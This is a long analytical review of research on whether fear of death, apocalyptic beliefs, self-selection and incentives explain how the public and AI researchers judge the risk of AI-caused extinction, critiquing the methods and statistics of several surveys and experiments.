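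Nearly a third of the Americans in the main study expected the world to end within their lifetime. The researchers had recruited people from particular religious groups, so this share may not apply to the whole country. But Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe...* reports that an even larger share think humanity is "living in the end times", so such beliefs are clearly common. Billet explained in an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by the end of the world, some people mean the collapse of civilisation, or its transformation into a utopia, rather than extinction.

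In the second part of the survey, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five types of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a tenth of the country's economic output.

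People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. This contradicts the idea that people who expect the end stop caring about the future. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw more danger, while those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. People who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but were also more willing to support extreme measures. The researchers found this combination puzzling.

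The technological category included disinformation as well as AI, so someone could rate technological risks as severe because they were worried about fake news. Only about 280 people would have answered questions about this category. The results are therefore weak evidence about how end-of-world beliefs relate to views on human extinction from AI in particular.

The survey also supports the simpler explanation of why soul believers accepted the article predicting humanity's end. Nonreligious people expected that end to come later than religious people did, so the article would have contradicted nonreligious readers' expectations more.

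According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, end-of-world beliefs were generally weaker among older people, except among evangelical Protestants and Muslims. This is weak evidence against the idea that people expect the world to end because their own death is approaching, since older people should then have stronger beliefs. The evidence is weak because being near death is different from fearing it, and because older people have fewer years left in which the world could end during their lifetime.

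### Why these correlations can't show distortion

StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, a substantial association equivalent to an *r* of about 0.39. There are several ways to explain this association besides apocalyptic beliefs distorting people's view of danger.

People's judgements of risk could also shape their beliefs about the end of the world. Someone who studies nuclear weapons for years and concludes that a war is likely will rate geopolitical risks as severe, and may also say that the end is near and that humans will cause it. The questions also overlap, because a person who thinks humans will soon destroy the world can hardly consider all the main global dangers minor.

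Something else might influence both answers, such as a habit of reading alarming news. Billet and colleagues controlled for several such factors, including neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories, and the associations remained. Statistical controls can only remove the influence of factors that researchers have measured, and only to the extent that the measurements are accurate.

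Even if end-of-world beliefs do cause people to judge risks differently, the judgements need not be distorted. A person who is convinced that God will decide when the world ends has a reason to conclude that martial law won't prevent it. We can't tell from a correlation between such beliefs and risk judgements whether the person has good grounds for the belief.

A correlation also cannot show whether people's estimates are too high or too low. If everyone in a survey raised their estimate of AI risk by 10 percentage points, the correlation between that estimate and every other answer would not change.

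An experiment could better test whether thinking about death impairs judgement by varying the quality of the argument people read. Researchers could give one group a well-supported argument that AI might cause human extinction and another group a seriously flawed one, after asking half of each group to think about death. If thinking about death made people reject both arguments equally, that would suggest a general reluctance to believe in extinction. If it made them worse at telling the well-supported argument from the flawed one, that would be much clearer evidence of impaired judgement.

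## Has fear of death been linked to attitudes to AI?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether reminders of death change how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. The closest experiments measure how such reminders change how much people like robots. Surveys have compared people's existential anxiety with their attitudes to AI. A few studies have tested how people respond to warnings about extinction, but they didn't measure thoughts of death.

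In a study in progress on defensiveness about AI, *Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era*, Zhou (2026) plans to compare people with high and low anxiety using questionnaires and interviews. Zhou predicts that the more anxious people will rely more on defences such as denial and repression. The conference abstract gives no results, and the design doesn't include a reminder of death.

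### Reminders of death and robots

Terror management theory gives some reason to expect hostility towards human-like machines. Many people take comfort in the idea that humans are special, and a machine that looks and acts like a person undermines that idea. Liu, Wan and Yi tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic with humanoid service robots, such as robot waiters. Across six studies, they reported that people responded less favourably to the robots when death was on their minds. They proposed that the robots threatened people's sense of human identity.

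*Going under Dr. Robot's knife* (2024) found a different pattern in an experiment on robot surgeons. In the experiment, 196 people considered an autonomous surgical robot that was either more or less human-like, and half of them thought about death first. Those who had not thought about death trusted the more human-like robot more and were more willing to let it operate on them. Thinking about death raised ratings of the less human-like robot to about the same level, but did not change ratings of the more human-like one. If human-like machines threaten people who are thinking about death, ratings of the more human-like robot should have fallen.

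A simpler explanation for the increase is that thinking about death makes people keener on surgery that might save them. The experiment was also small, with about 49 people in each group. A reminder of death had to shift ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations to reach significance, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on ratings of the human-like robot.

*Get Close to the Robot* likewise found that a greater perceived risk from COVID-19 made customers engage more with service robots. Again, fear of death need not be the reason. Someone who wants to avoid infection might sensibly prefer a robot to a human waiter, who could cough on them.

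Two teams have tested human-like products, both using coffee machines, and their results conflict. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Anthropomorphic Design in Mortality Salience Situations*, expected a human-like product to comfort people who had been thinking about death, by providing something like company. In their first experiment, 160 people at a Chinese university wrote about dying or about having a tooth out, then rated a coffee machine with or without human features on a seven-point scale.

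| Participants wrote about | Human-like machine | Ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.40 | 2.76 |
| Having a tooth out | 3.43 | 3.88 |

The difference between the two machines after writing about death had a *t* statistic of 20.6, with 40 people in each group. In standard deviations, that is

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 20.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{40}} \approx 4.6$$

For comparison, men and women differ in height by about two standard deviations. With a difference of 4.6, almost everyone who saw the human-like machine would have liked it more than almost anyone who saw the ordinary one. The control group's ratings were also oddly low, averaging below 4, when 30 people in a pilot test had rated the attractiveness of the two designs at 5.50 and 5.27. The later questions also covered willingness to buy, which might explain part of the drop. Still, an effect this large is more likely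 to come from a problem with the data, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted, than from fear of death.

Researchers in Turkey ran a very similar test on 219 students in May and June 2020. One version of their machine had two buttons side by side, like a pair of eyes, and the other had one button above the other. Writing about death had no detectable effect on how much students liked either version or wanted to buy it. In a second experiment, each participant saw both versions. People strongly preferred the human-like one, but a reminder of death did not change that preference. The pandemic may have kept death on everyone's mind, including the control group's. But a true effect anywhere near 4.6 would have shown up with only a handful of people in each group.

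Robots might also remind people of death. In one experiment, elderly people living in institutions watched a video of either a human caregiver or a care robot that did not look human. The two groups did not differ significantly in death anxiety or in how easily thoughts of death came to mind.

### Why a robot waiter is a poor stand-in for an extinction argument

Even if reminders of death reliably made people dislike humanoid waiters, it would be unclear what that implied about judgements of AI catastrophe. Rating a waiter is a matter of taste, and someone can find humanoid robots creepy while thinking extinction from AI is absurd.

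These experiments also vary how human-like a machine is, which has little to do with the danger. Arguments about extinction concern AI systems that are extremely capable and pursue the wrong goals, whether or not they resemble humans. Because most of the experiments compare a human-like machine with an ordinary one, they can miss a change in attitudes to machines in general. If thinking about death made people more wary of both by the same amount, the difference between them would not change.

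The direction of any bias is also unclear, because a dislike of robot waiters could accompany either more or less belief in AI catastrophe. If a reminder of death makes people more hostile to AI, they might be readier to believe that it will do something terrible, which would bias their estimates of the risk upward. But they might also resent an argument that puts machines in control of humanity's future, and reject it.

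The robot surgeon is a slightly better comparison, because people had to decide whether to trust an autonomous system with their lives. Taken at face value, the result suggests that thinking about death makes people more trusting of AI. But surgery can save the patient's life, and there is no similar benefit in an argument that AI will cause extinction. The result is more relevant to people who hope AI will cure ageing, though it still concerns only trust in one machine during one operation.

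### Surveys of existential anxiety about AI

In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They reported that 96% feared death in connection with AI, the most striking figure in this literature. They also warned of a "potential psychological pandemic", which the figure does not support.

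Alkhalifah and colleagues added "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each of the 13 yes-or-no statements in a general questionnaire about existential anxiety. For example, participants had to say whether, in terms of recent AI development, they often thought about death and this made them anxious. Someone who has always been afraid of dying could easily say yes without thinking about AI.

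Some of the answers suggest that the wording confused people. With the added phrase before it, 82% disagreed with the statement "I know life has meaning". It's hard to believe that four-fifths of a Saudi sample doubted this because of AI. They may have misread the sentence, or the answers may be reversed in the published table.

The method of counting also inflated the total. The questionnaire had two statements about death, one of which described *not* being anxious about it. On the first, 271 people gave the anxious answer, but on the second only 185 did. The reported total of 288 is possible only if one anxious answer was enough to count. If so, the number who gave the anxious answer to both statements was

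$$271 + 185 - 288 = 168$$

or 56% of the sample.

Of the 143 participants who said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT, 138 (97%) still counted as fearing death because of AI, compared with 92% of the 65 who had tried ChatGPT. This is the clearest sign that the survey did not measure fear of AI. Alkhalifah and colleagues could have given half the sample the original questionnaire, without the added phrase. If about 96% of that half had also counted as fearing death, the result would clearly have had nothing to do with AI.

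The sample also has problems. The researchers recruited participants through social media, with a survey in English, and about three-quarters were 30 or younger. They excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental health disorder, which should have lowered the sample's level of anxiety.

In the survey, people who strongly agreed that AI might replace them at work scored 9.35 out of 13 for existential anxiety, compared with 5.85 for those who strongly disagreed. The two groups differed much less on fear of death, with 97% of the first group and 88% of the second counted as afraid. Job fears were significantly linked with emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation, but not with fear of death. The survey therefore gives no sign that people who worry about AI are especially afraid of dying, though there was little room for a difference because nearly everyone counted as fearing death.

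In *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety*, a master's thesis from Başkent University in Turkey, Ermut (2024) took a better approach by measuring existential concerns separately from views of AI. The 323 participants completed a 22-item questionnaire about concerns such as death, loneliness and meaninglessness, as well as separate scales of general attitudes to AI and anxiety about it.

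| Measures compared | Correlation (*r*) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Existential concerns and positive attitudes to AI | 0.02 | −0.09 to 0.13 |
| Existential concerns and AI anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Positive attitudes to AI and AI anxiety | −0.68 | −0.73 to −0.62 |

Existential concerns were unrelated to whether people thought well or badly of AI. They were weakly associated with AI anxiety, accounting for about 5% of the differences between people. Neither scale measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, and the anxiety scale covered matters such as learning to use AI and losing one's job to it.

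Only five of the 22 items were about fear of death, and Ermut did not report how those five correlated with views of AI. The thesis does give average death anxiety scores by experience with AI. On a scale from 5 to 25, the 38 participants who developed AI tools averaged 10.9, and the 53 who did not use AI averaged 11.6. The gap of about 0.14 standard deviations is far too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. This does not support the idea that people who build AI have an unusual fear of death, though these were software developers on social media, not researchers at leading AI companies.

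### Fear of death, general anxiety and fear of AI

Researchers in this area use "anxiety" to mean several different things. A review called *Artificial intelligence anxiety* defines its subject as fear, anxiety and stress that come from not understanding or controlling what AI might do. Death anxiety is a lasting fear of dying. Neuroticism is a general tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable. People who score high on one often score high on the others, so a correlation between two can easily reflect the third.

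Suppose death anxiety correlates at 0.4 with neuroticism, and neuroticism correlates at 0.3 with worry about AI. Death anxiety would then correlate with worry about AI at 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12, even if fear of dying had no influence on that worry. In a survey the size of Ermut's, that correlation would be statistically significant, and someone could report it as evidence that AI worries come from fear of death. To rule out neuroticism as the explanation, researchers need to measure both traits and check whether death anxiety still predicts worry about AI among people who are equally neurotic.

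In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano measured neuroticism but not death anxiety. They surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, half of whom had first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Those who were more neurotic or lonelier viewed AI's large-scale impact less favourably, while those with higher self-esteem, better social skills or more comfort with technology viewed it more favourably.

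Terror management theory can explain most of this, because it predicts that people with low self-esteem or few close relationships will find a threatening technology more frightening. But lonely and neurotic people tend to be gloomier about many things, which would also explain the pattern without any reference to death. The survey can't distinguish the two explanations. It is also more than three years old, and respondents indicated agreement with statements about AI rather than giving probabilities.

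Other surveys measure fear of AI itself, so their results are close to circular. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about a point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. People who feared this more also expected worse consequences, with a correlation of 0.51. But for one of the fear questions, people rated their concern that AI would "surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable". Anyone who expects that outcome has a reason to be concerned about it, so the correlation doesn't show that fear produced the expectation.

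Believing that AI will cause a catastrophe can also make people more afraid of death. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), which analysed online posts, describes someone who was "genuinely terrified" after following expert discussions of AI risk and began to panic about dying young. A few posts can't show how common this is. But if people become afraid of dying because they believe AI will kill them, a survey would find a correlation between death anxiety and belief in catastrophe, and the belief would be causing the anxiety.

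### Do people reject warnings about extinction?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use terror management theory to advise campaigners against talking about extinction. They argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" reminds people of death and makes them defensive, so most will dismiss it. The evidence they cite includes the 1989 bond-setting experiments, but those measured punishment, not whether people rejected information about a danger.

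The team also tested 18 messages, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

This is useful evidence about which messages motivate people, but it doesn't support the explanation based on death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern death on a huge scale, did better than those about existential risk, inequality or mental health. In focus groups about children, participants repeatedly brought up teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots, so thoughts of death didn't stop them from engaging with that theme. Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations, that people underestimate exponential growth and that they struggle to engage with dangers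 unlike anything they have experienced. The second fits the results better than avoidance of death does. People may also have believed the low-ranking messages but cared more about jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, provide the best evidence on how people react to extinction warnings. They ran three preregistered experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

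In each experiment, some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

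Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings, compared with reading no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. If none were true, three or four would still be significant by chance, so they adjusted the *p*-values.

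| Judgement | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
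| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about existential threats became somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause them. The change was 6% or 7% of the range on the five-point scale, and about 3% on the ten-point scale, where it was not significant after adjustment. Participants still rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, and thought AI was less capable of causing them.

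The ratings rose, which counts against the strongest version of the avoidance claim, that extinction warnings usually provoke enough defensiveness to outweigh their persuasive effect. Some participants may still have been defensive. The headlines might have raised the ratings by 0.4, rather than 0.28, if no one had minded thinking about extinction. Some people may also have lowered their ratings while more raised them. And participants may have repeated what they had just read without changing their minds.

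Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether the headlines brought death to mind, because they were not testing terror management theory. A direct test could use the usual writing task, asking half of the people in the existential and control groups to write about death before they read anything. With about 1,200 people in each of the four groups, roughly the size of the groups in the third experiment, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.16 standard deviations in the effect of the headlines. That would be enough to detect the larger of the plausible effects of a death reminder, but not one as small as 0.07.

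A longer and more forceful warning also did not make people dismiss the risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The median estimate afterwards was 70%.

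Trippenbach and colleagues had used that book's title as their example of a message that most people would dismiss, and these newcomers didn't dismiss it. But people who choose to spend an evening hearing about extinction probably don't avoid thinking about death. There was also no comparison group, and participants may have wanted to please the speakers. The event shows that a warning about everyone dying can persuade a willing audience, but not how an unwilling one would react.

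### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a different concern, that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a finite pool of worry might explain such a distraction. If people can only worry so much, becoming more worried about one danger should make them less worried about others.

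The results mostly go against this. Six of the seven estimates for present harms in the table are positive, although only one is significant after adjustment. The exception is from the second experiment, where the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42, narrowly missing significance. It rose slightly in the third experiment, which was larger. In a University of Zurich statement about the research, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present problems.

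*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should generally assume claims of this kind are false, because concern about one danger from AI tends to go with concern about others. The post objects to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom", but points out that this description makes the finding more credible, because any bias Hoes had would be against the people the result helps.

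The experiments are weaker evidence against a finite pool of worry in general, because they compared worries about AI only with one another. Two worries about the same technology may rise together even if both compete with worry about climate change or war. Rating scales also let people mark every problem as serious without having to choose between them. Someone who gives both extinction and biased algorithms nine out of ten may still have only one evening a month for campaigning. A short survey also couldn't show how months of news coverage affect people, or how newspapers and governments divide limited space and money between the two kinds of risk.

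## Does fear of death explain what AI researchers believe?

No published study appears to have measured death anxiety in AI researchers or tested whether reminders of death change their views. The most direct evidence comes from Ermut's thesis, in which people who developed AI tools scored about the same on fear of death as people who didn't use AI.

This gap would be easy to fill. A survey of about 780 researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between death anxiety and estimates of AI risk, and two surveys since 2023 have reached several times that many people. Their organisers would only have had to add short questionnaires on death anxiety and neuroticism.

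### How researchers divide over catastrophe

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from researchers who had recently published AI papers. Of these, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team, from University College London (UCL), ran the survey in June and July 2024 and first published results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

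The survey also asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control, meaning the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%).

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention extinction gets, but it doesn't measure how many researchers think extinction is a serious possibility. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still worry most about misuse, because misuse is already happening.

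In a more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. If organisations and governments took no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or developing weapons, a 21.5% chance.

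These numbers include catastrophes far smaller than extinction. The study counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, and also a loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody died. Experts willing to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk may also be more worried than most experts.

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey, and the results later appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. For one version of the question, Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because some people gave much higher numbers.

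Critics thought the survey leaned towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested that people keen to be heard would be more likely to respond.

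Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. An influx of people already worried about AI is unlikely to have produced that result.

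The reply is less convincing about the wording of the questions, since people who have barely thought about a subject may be especially easy to influence. Grace mentions a 2023 study in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. That group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that this effect is widespread and notes that it has been observed only once. Even a far smaller effect of wording could matter more than the one to seven percentage point shift that a reminder of death could plausibly cause.

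The two groups of researchers have also criticised each other's methods. AI Impacts gives the UCL survey's response rate as 4%, compared with 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started it. Their final analysis included only 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited. Most of the people contacted for each survey did not respond, so neither survey shows what those people believe.

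Famous researchers are a poor guide to the profession. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* describes the journalist Alex Reisner's report from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Reisner thought many developers were working on tangible problems while prominent figures talked about imagined ones. In a talk there, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained of hearing only about "mass unemployment versus human extinction". The psychology of a few prominent speakers wouldn't explain why thousands of less visible researchers gave the answers they did.

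### What would a researcher be defending?

Science is an obvious candidate for a researcher's worldview. It is a shared project that outlasts the people who work on it, so contributing to it offers symbolic immortality. A researcher who thinks extinction arguments are unscientific might judge them more harshly after thinking about death.

Some researchers reject these arguments in the name of science. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. One respondent objected to a reading that extrapolated from past trends, writing that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows you can't do that. The respondent could have been defending their identity as a scientist, but the remark is also an ordinary objection to extrapolation. Other researchers might think that a good scientist takes disturbing arguments seriously.

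Secular people show little sign of turning to science when they think about death. In the experiment by Zarzeczna and Preston, described earlier, a reminder of death did not make people find more spiritual meaning in science. This held after accounting for how strongly they believed in science as a way of knowing, although those with stronger beliefs found more spiritual meaning in science overall.

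Zarzeczna and Preston's experiment tested whether members of the public embraced science more after a reminder of death. It did not measure whether science made them less anxious. Zarzeczna and Preston cite a 2019 study in which affirming a belief in science failed to protect scientists from acute stress, but stress is different from fear of death. They also suggest that a private sense of wonder may offer less symbolic immortality than a worldview shared with a group, so a researcher's loyalty to a field might work differently from wonder.

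AI researchers may also be defending the hope that technology will let them live much longer. *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (2018), by Uri Lifshin and other terror management researchers, found that reminding less religious people of death made them more supportive of indefinite life extension. It also made them believe less in an afterlife, and a statistical analysis suggested that this loss of belief accounted for the greater support. Reading an essay that argued life extension was plausible had similar effects.

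If secular AI researchers respond as the study's less religious participants did, thoughts of death could make them more eager for AI that might cure ageing. This is some evidence for the hope claim, but the study measured support for life extension, not beliefs about danger. The effect also appeared only among less religious participants, and effects found in only one subgroup have often proved unreliable in this field.

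*Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether the prospect of life extension keeps thoughts of death away. In the experiment, 110 American students wrote about death and then read one of three articles, suggesting that indefinite life extension was possible, that consciousness continues after death, or that teleportation was possible. They then did a word-fragment task.

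| Article | Death-related words, men | Death-related words, women |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| Consciousness after death | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| Teleportation | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Men who read about life extension completed significantly fewer death-related words than men who read about consciousness after death. But the second article was partly about death, so it may have made readers think about death. The difference between men who read about life extension and men who read about teleportation, the more neutral comparison, was not significant. Only 34 participants were men, about 11 per article. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants' religiosity did not affect how they responded.

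Lifshin and colleagues report that men generally support life extension more than women do, and 81% of the AI researchers in the UCL survey were men. If hope for a longer life lowered estimates of AI risk, we might expect women in the field to be more worried than men. In the AI Impacts survey, however, women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. This is only weak evidence against the hope claim, because men and women in AI differ in many other ways.

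### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Some researchers may dismiss catastrophic risk because they have never studied the case for it. If so, researchers who know less about the case should be less worried, and learning more about it should change their minds.

Field tested both predictions. Participants rated their familiarity with terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. Nearly two-thirds had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The more familiar people were with the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement.

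Even that may come mostly from the few safety researchers in the sample. The table shows average agreement on a five-point scale. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
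| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. Their views were so different from everyone else's that being a safety researcher would correlate at about −0.39 with believing the risks are overstated. If it also correlated at 0.5 with knowing the term, familiarity and belief would correlate at −0.39 × 0.5, or about −0.2, even if knowing the term had no effect on anyone's opinion.

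The second prediction had less support. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after. One text was a vivid story about the near future, another was a leading AI researcher's summary of the problem, and a third was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed people's views much. But with about 22 people per text, a difference between two texts had to be about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of what someone would believe after studying the subject.

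The larger AI Impacts survey suggests that familiarity with the topic makes only a modest difference. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities of extinction that were similar to or somewhat higher than those from respondents who had thought less. Worry could also lead people to read about safety, so even a strong correlation between familiarity and concern would not show that ignorance causes people to dismiss the risk.

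### Different expectations about AI

Researchers may disagree about how dangerous AI is because they disagree about what it will become. If so, people who expect very capable, independent AI systems will worry more about losing control of them.

The surveys fit this prediction fairly well. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype worried 10% of those who disagreed and 2% of those who agreed. Field found a similar divide between people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Truong and colleagues' podcast guests also disagreed most often about what causes what.

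But the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So expecting powerful AI goes with more worry in some people and more enthusiasm in others, perhaps depending on whether they think developers can control it.

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The two groups disagreed strongly about the danger, but their views were closer when they were asked about the next thousand years. Over that period, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of severe harm from AI was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Severe harm meant a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. People who could not bear to think about catastrophe would be unlikely to give it a 30% chance.

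A defender of the avoidance claim could answer that a disaster in the year 2900 isn't frightening because everyone alive today expects to be dead by then. This answer works for fear of one's own death, but less well for symbolic immortality, which even a distant extinction would end. The definition also included outcomes in which humanity survives. In addition, 22 people selected for their strong opinions can't represent AI researchers in general.

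Fear of death could also shape what researchers expect from AI. A researcher who finds the thought of extinction unbearable might conclude that AGI is a century away. One could test this by asking researchers to forecast some developments that seem dangerous and others that don't, such as better weather prediction. If sceptics expect slow progress on all of them, they probably just have a different view of the technology. Fear becomes a more plausible explanation if they expect slow progress only on the developments that seem dangerous.

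### Who goes into safety work?

People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine-learning students, 100 think catastrophe is likely. If half of those 100 and 1% of the other 900 go into safety, the field gains 50 people who think catastrophe is likely and nine who don't. About 85% of its new members then hold that view, although nobody has changed their mind.

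Self-selection would produce a large gap between safety researchers and everyone else, and Field found one. But most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, so they may not be typical of safety researchers in general. The audience at Kestin and Soares's Harvard event was also self-selected. Before the talk, the median attendee put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment in the 40% to 60% range.

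A gap like this could also arise if safety researchers became more worried after joining the field, because of what they learned or because their colleagues expected it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey students before they chose a career and again several years later. If selection explains the whole gap, the students who became safety researchers should be as worried in the first survey as in the second.

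Selection could make fear of death appear to influence researchers' estimates of AI risk when it doesn't. If anxious people are drawn to work that protects others, safety researchers would score higher than other AI researchers on both death anxiety and estimates of AI risk, even if the anxiety had affected only their choice of job.

People who think AI is dangerous may avoid jobs making it more powerful, which should leave AI companies with less worried staff. The UCL survey doesn't support this. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share who worried most about existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. But "industry" includes many firms that don't build frontier AI systems, so the comparison may miss a difference at the leading companies.

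### Money and status

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch in October 2024, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng listed several incentives for exaggerating the danger of AI. A company can use fear to argue for rules that burden its competitors, or to persuade investors that its technology is valuable. Individuals get attention and can present themselves as saviours. Ng had also seen people give mild warnings, receive praise and then become more alarmist, until they felt obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

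This predicts that warnings will be strongest where an audience rewards them. It can't easily explain the AI Impacts results, because respondents gained no public attention by giving a high estimate. It might explain why some famous people talk about extinction more often or more dramatically than their colleagues. Ng adds that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about the merits of policies.

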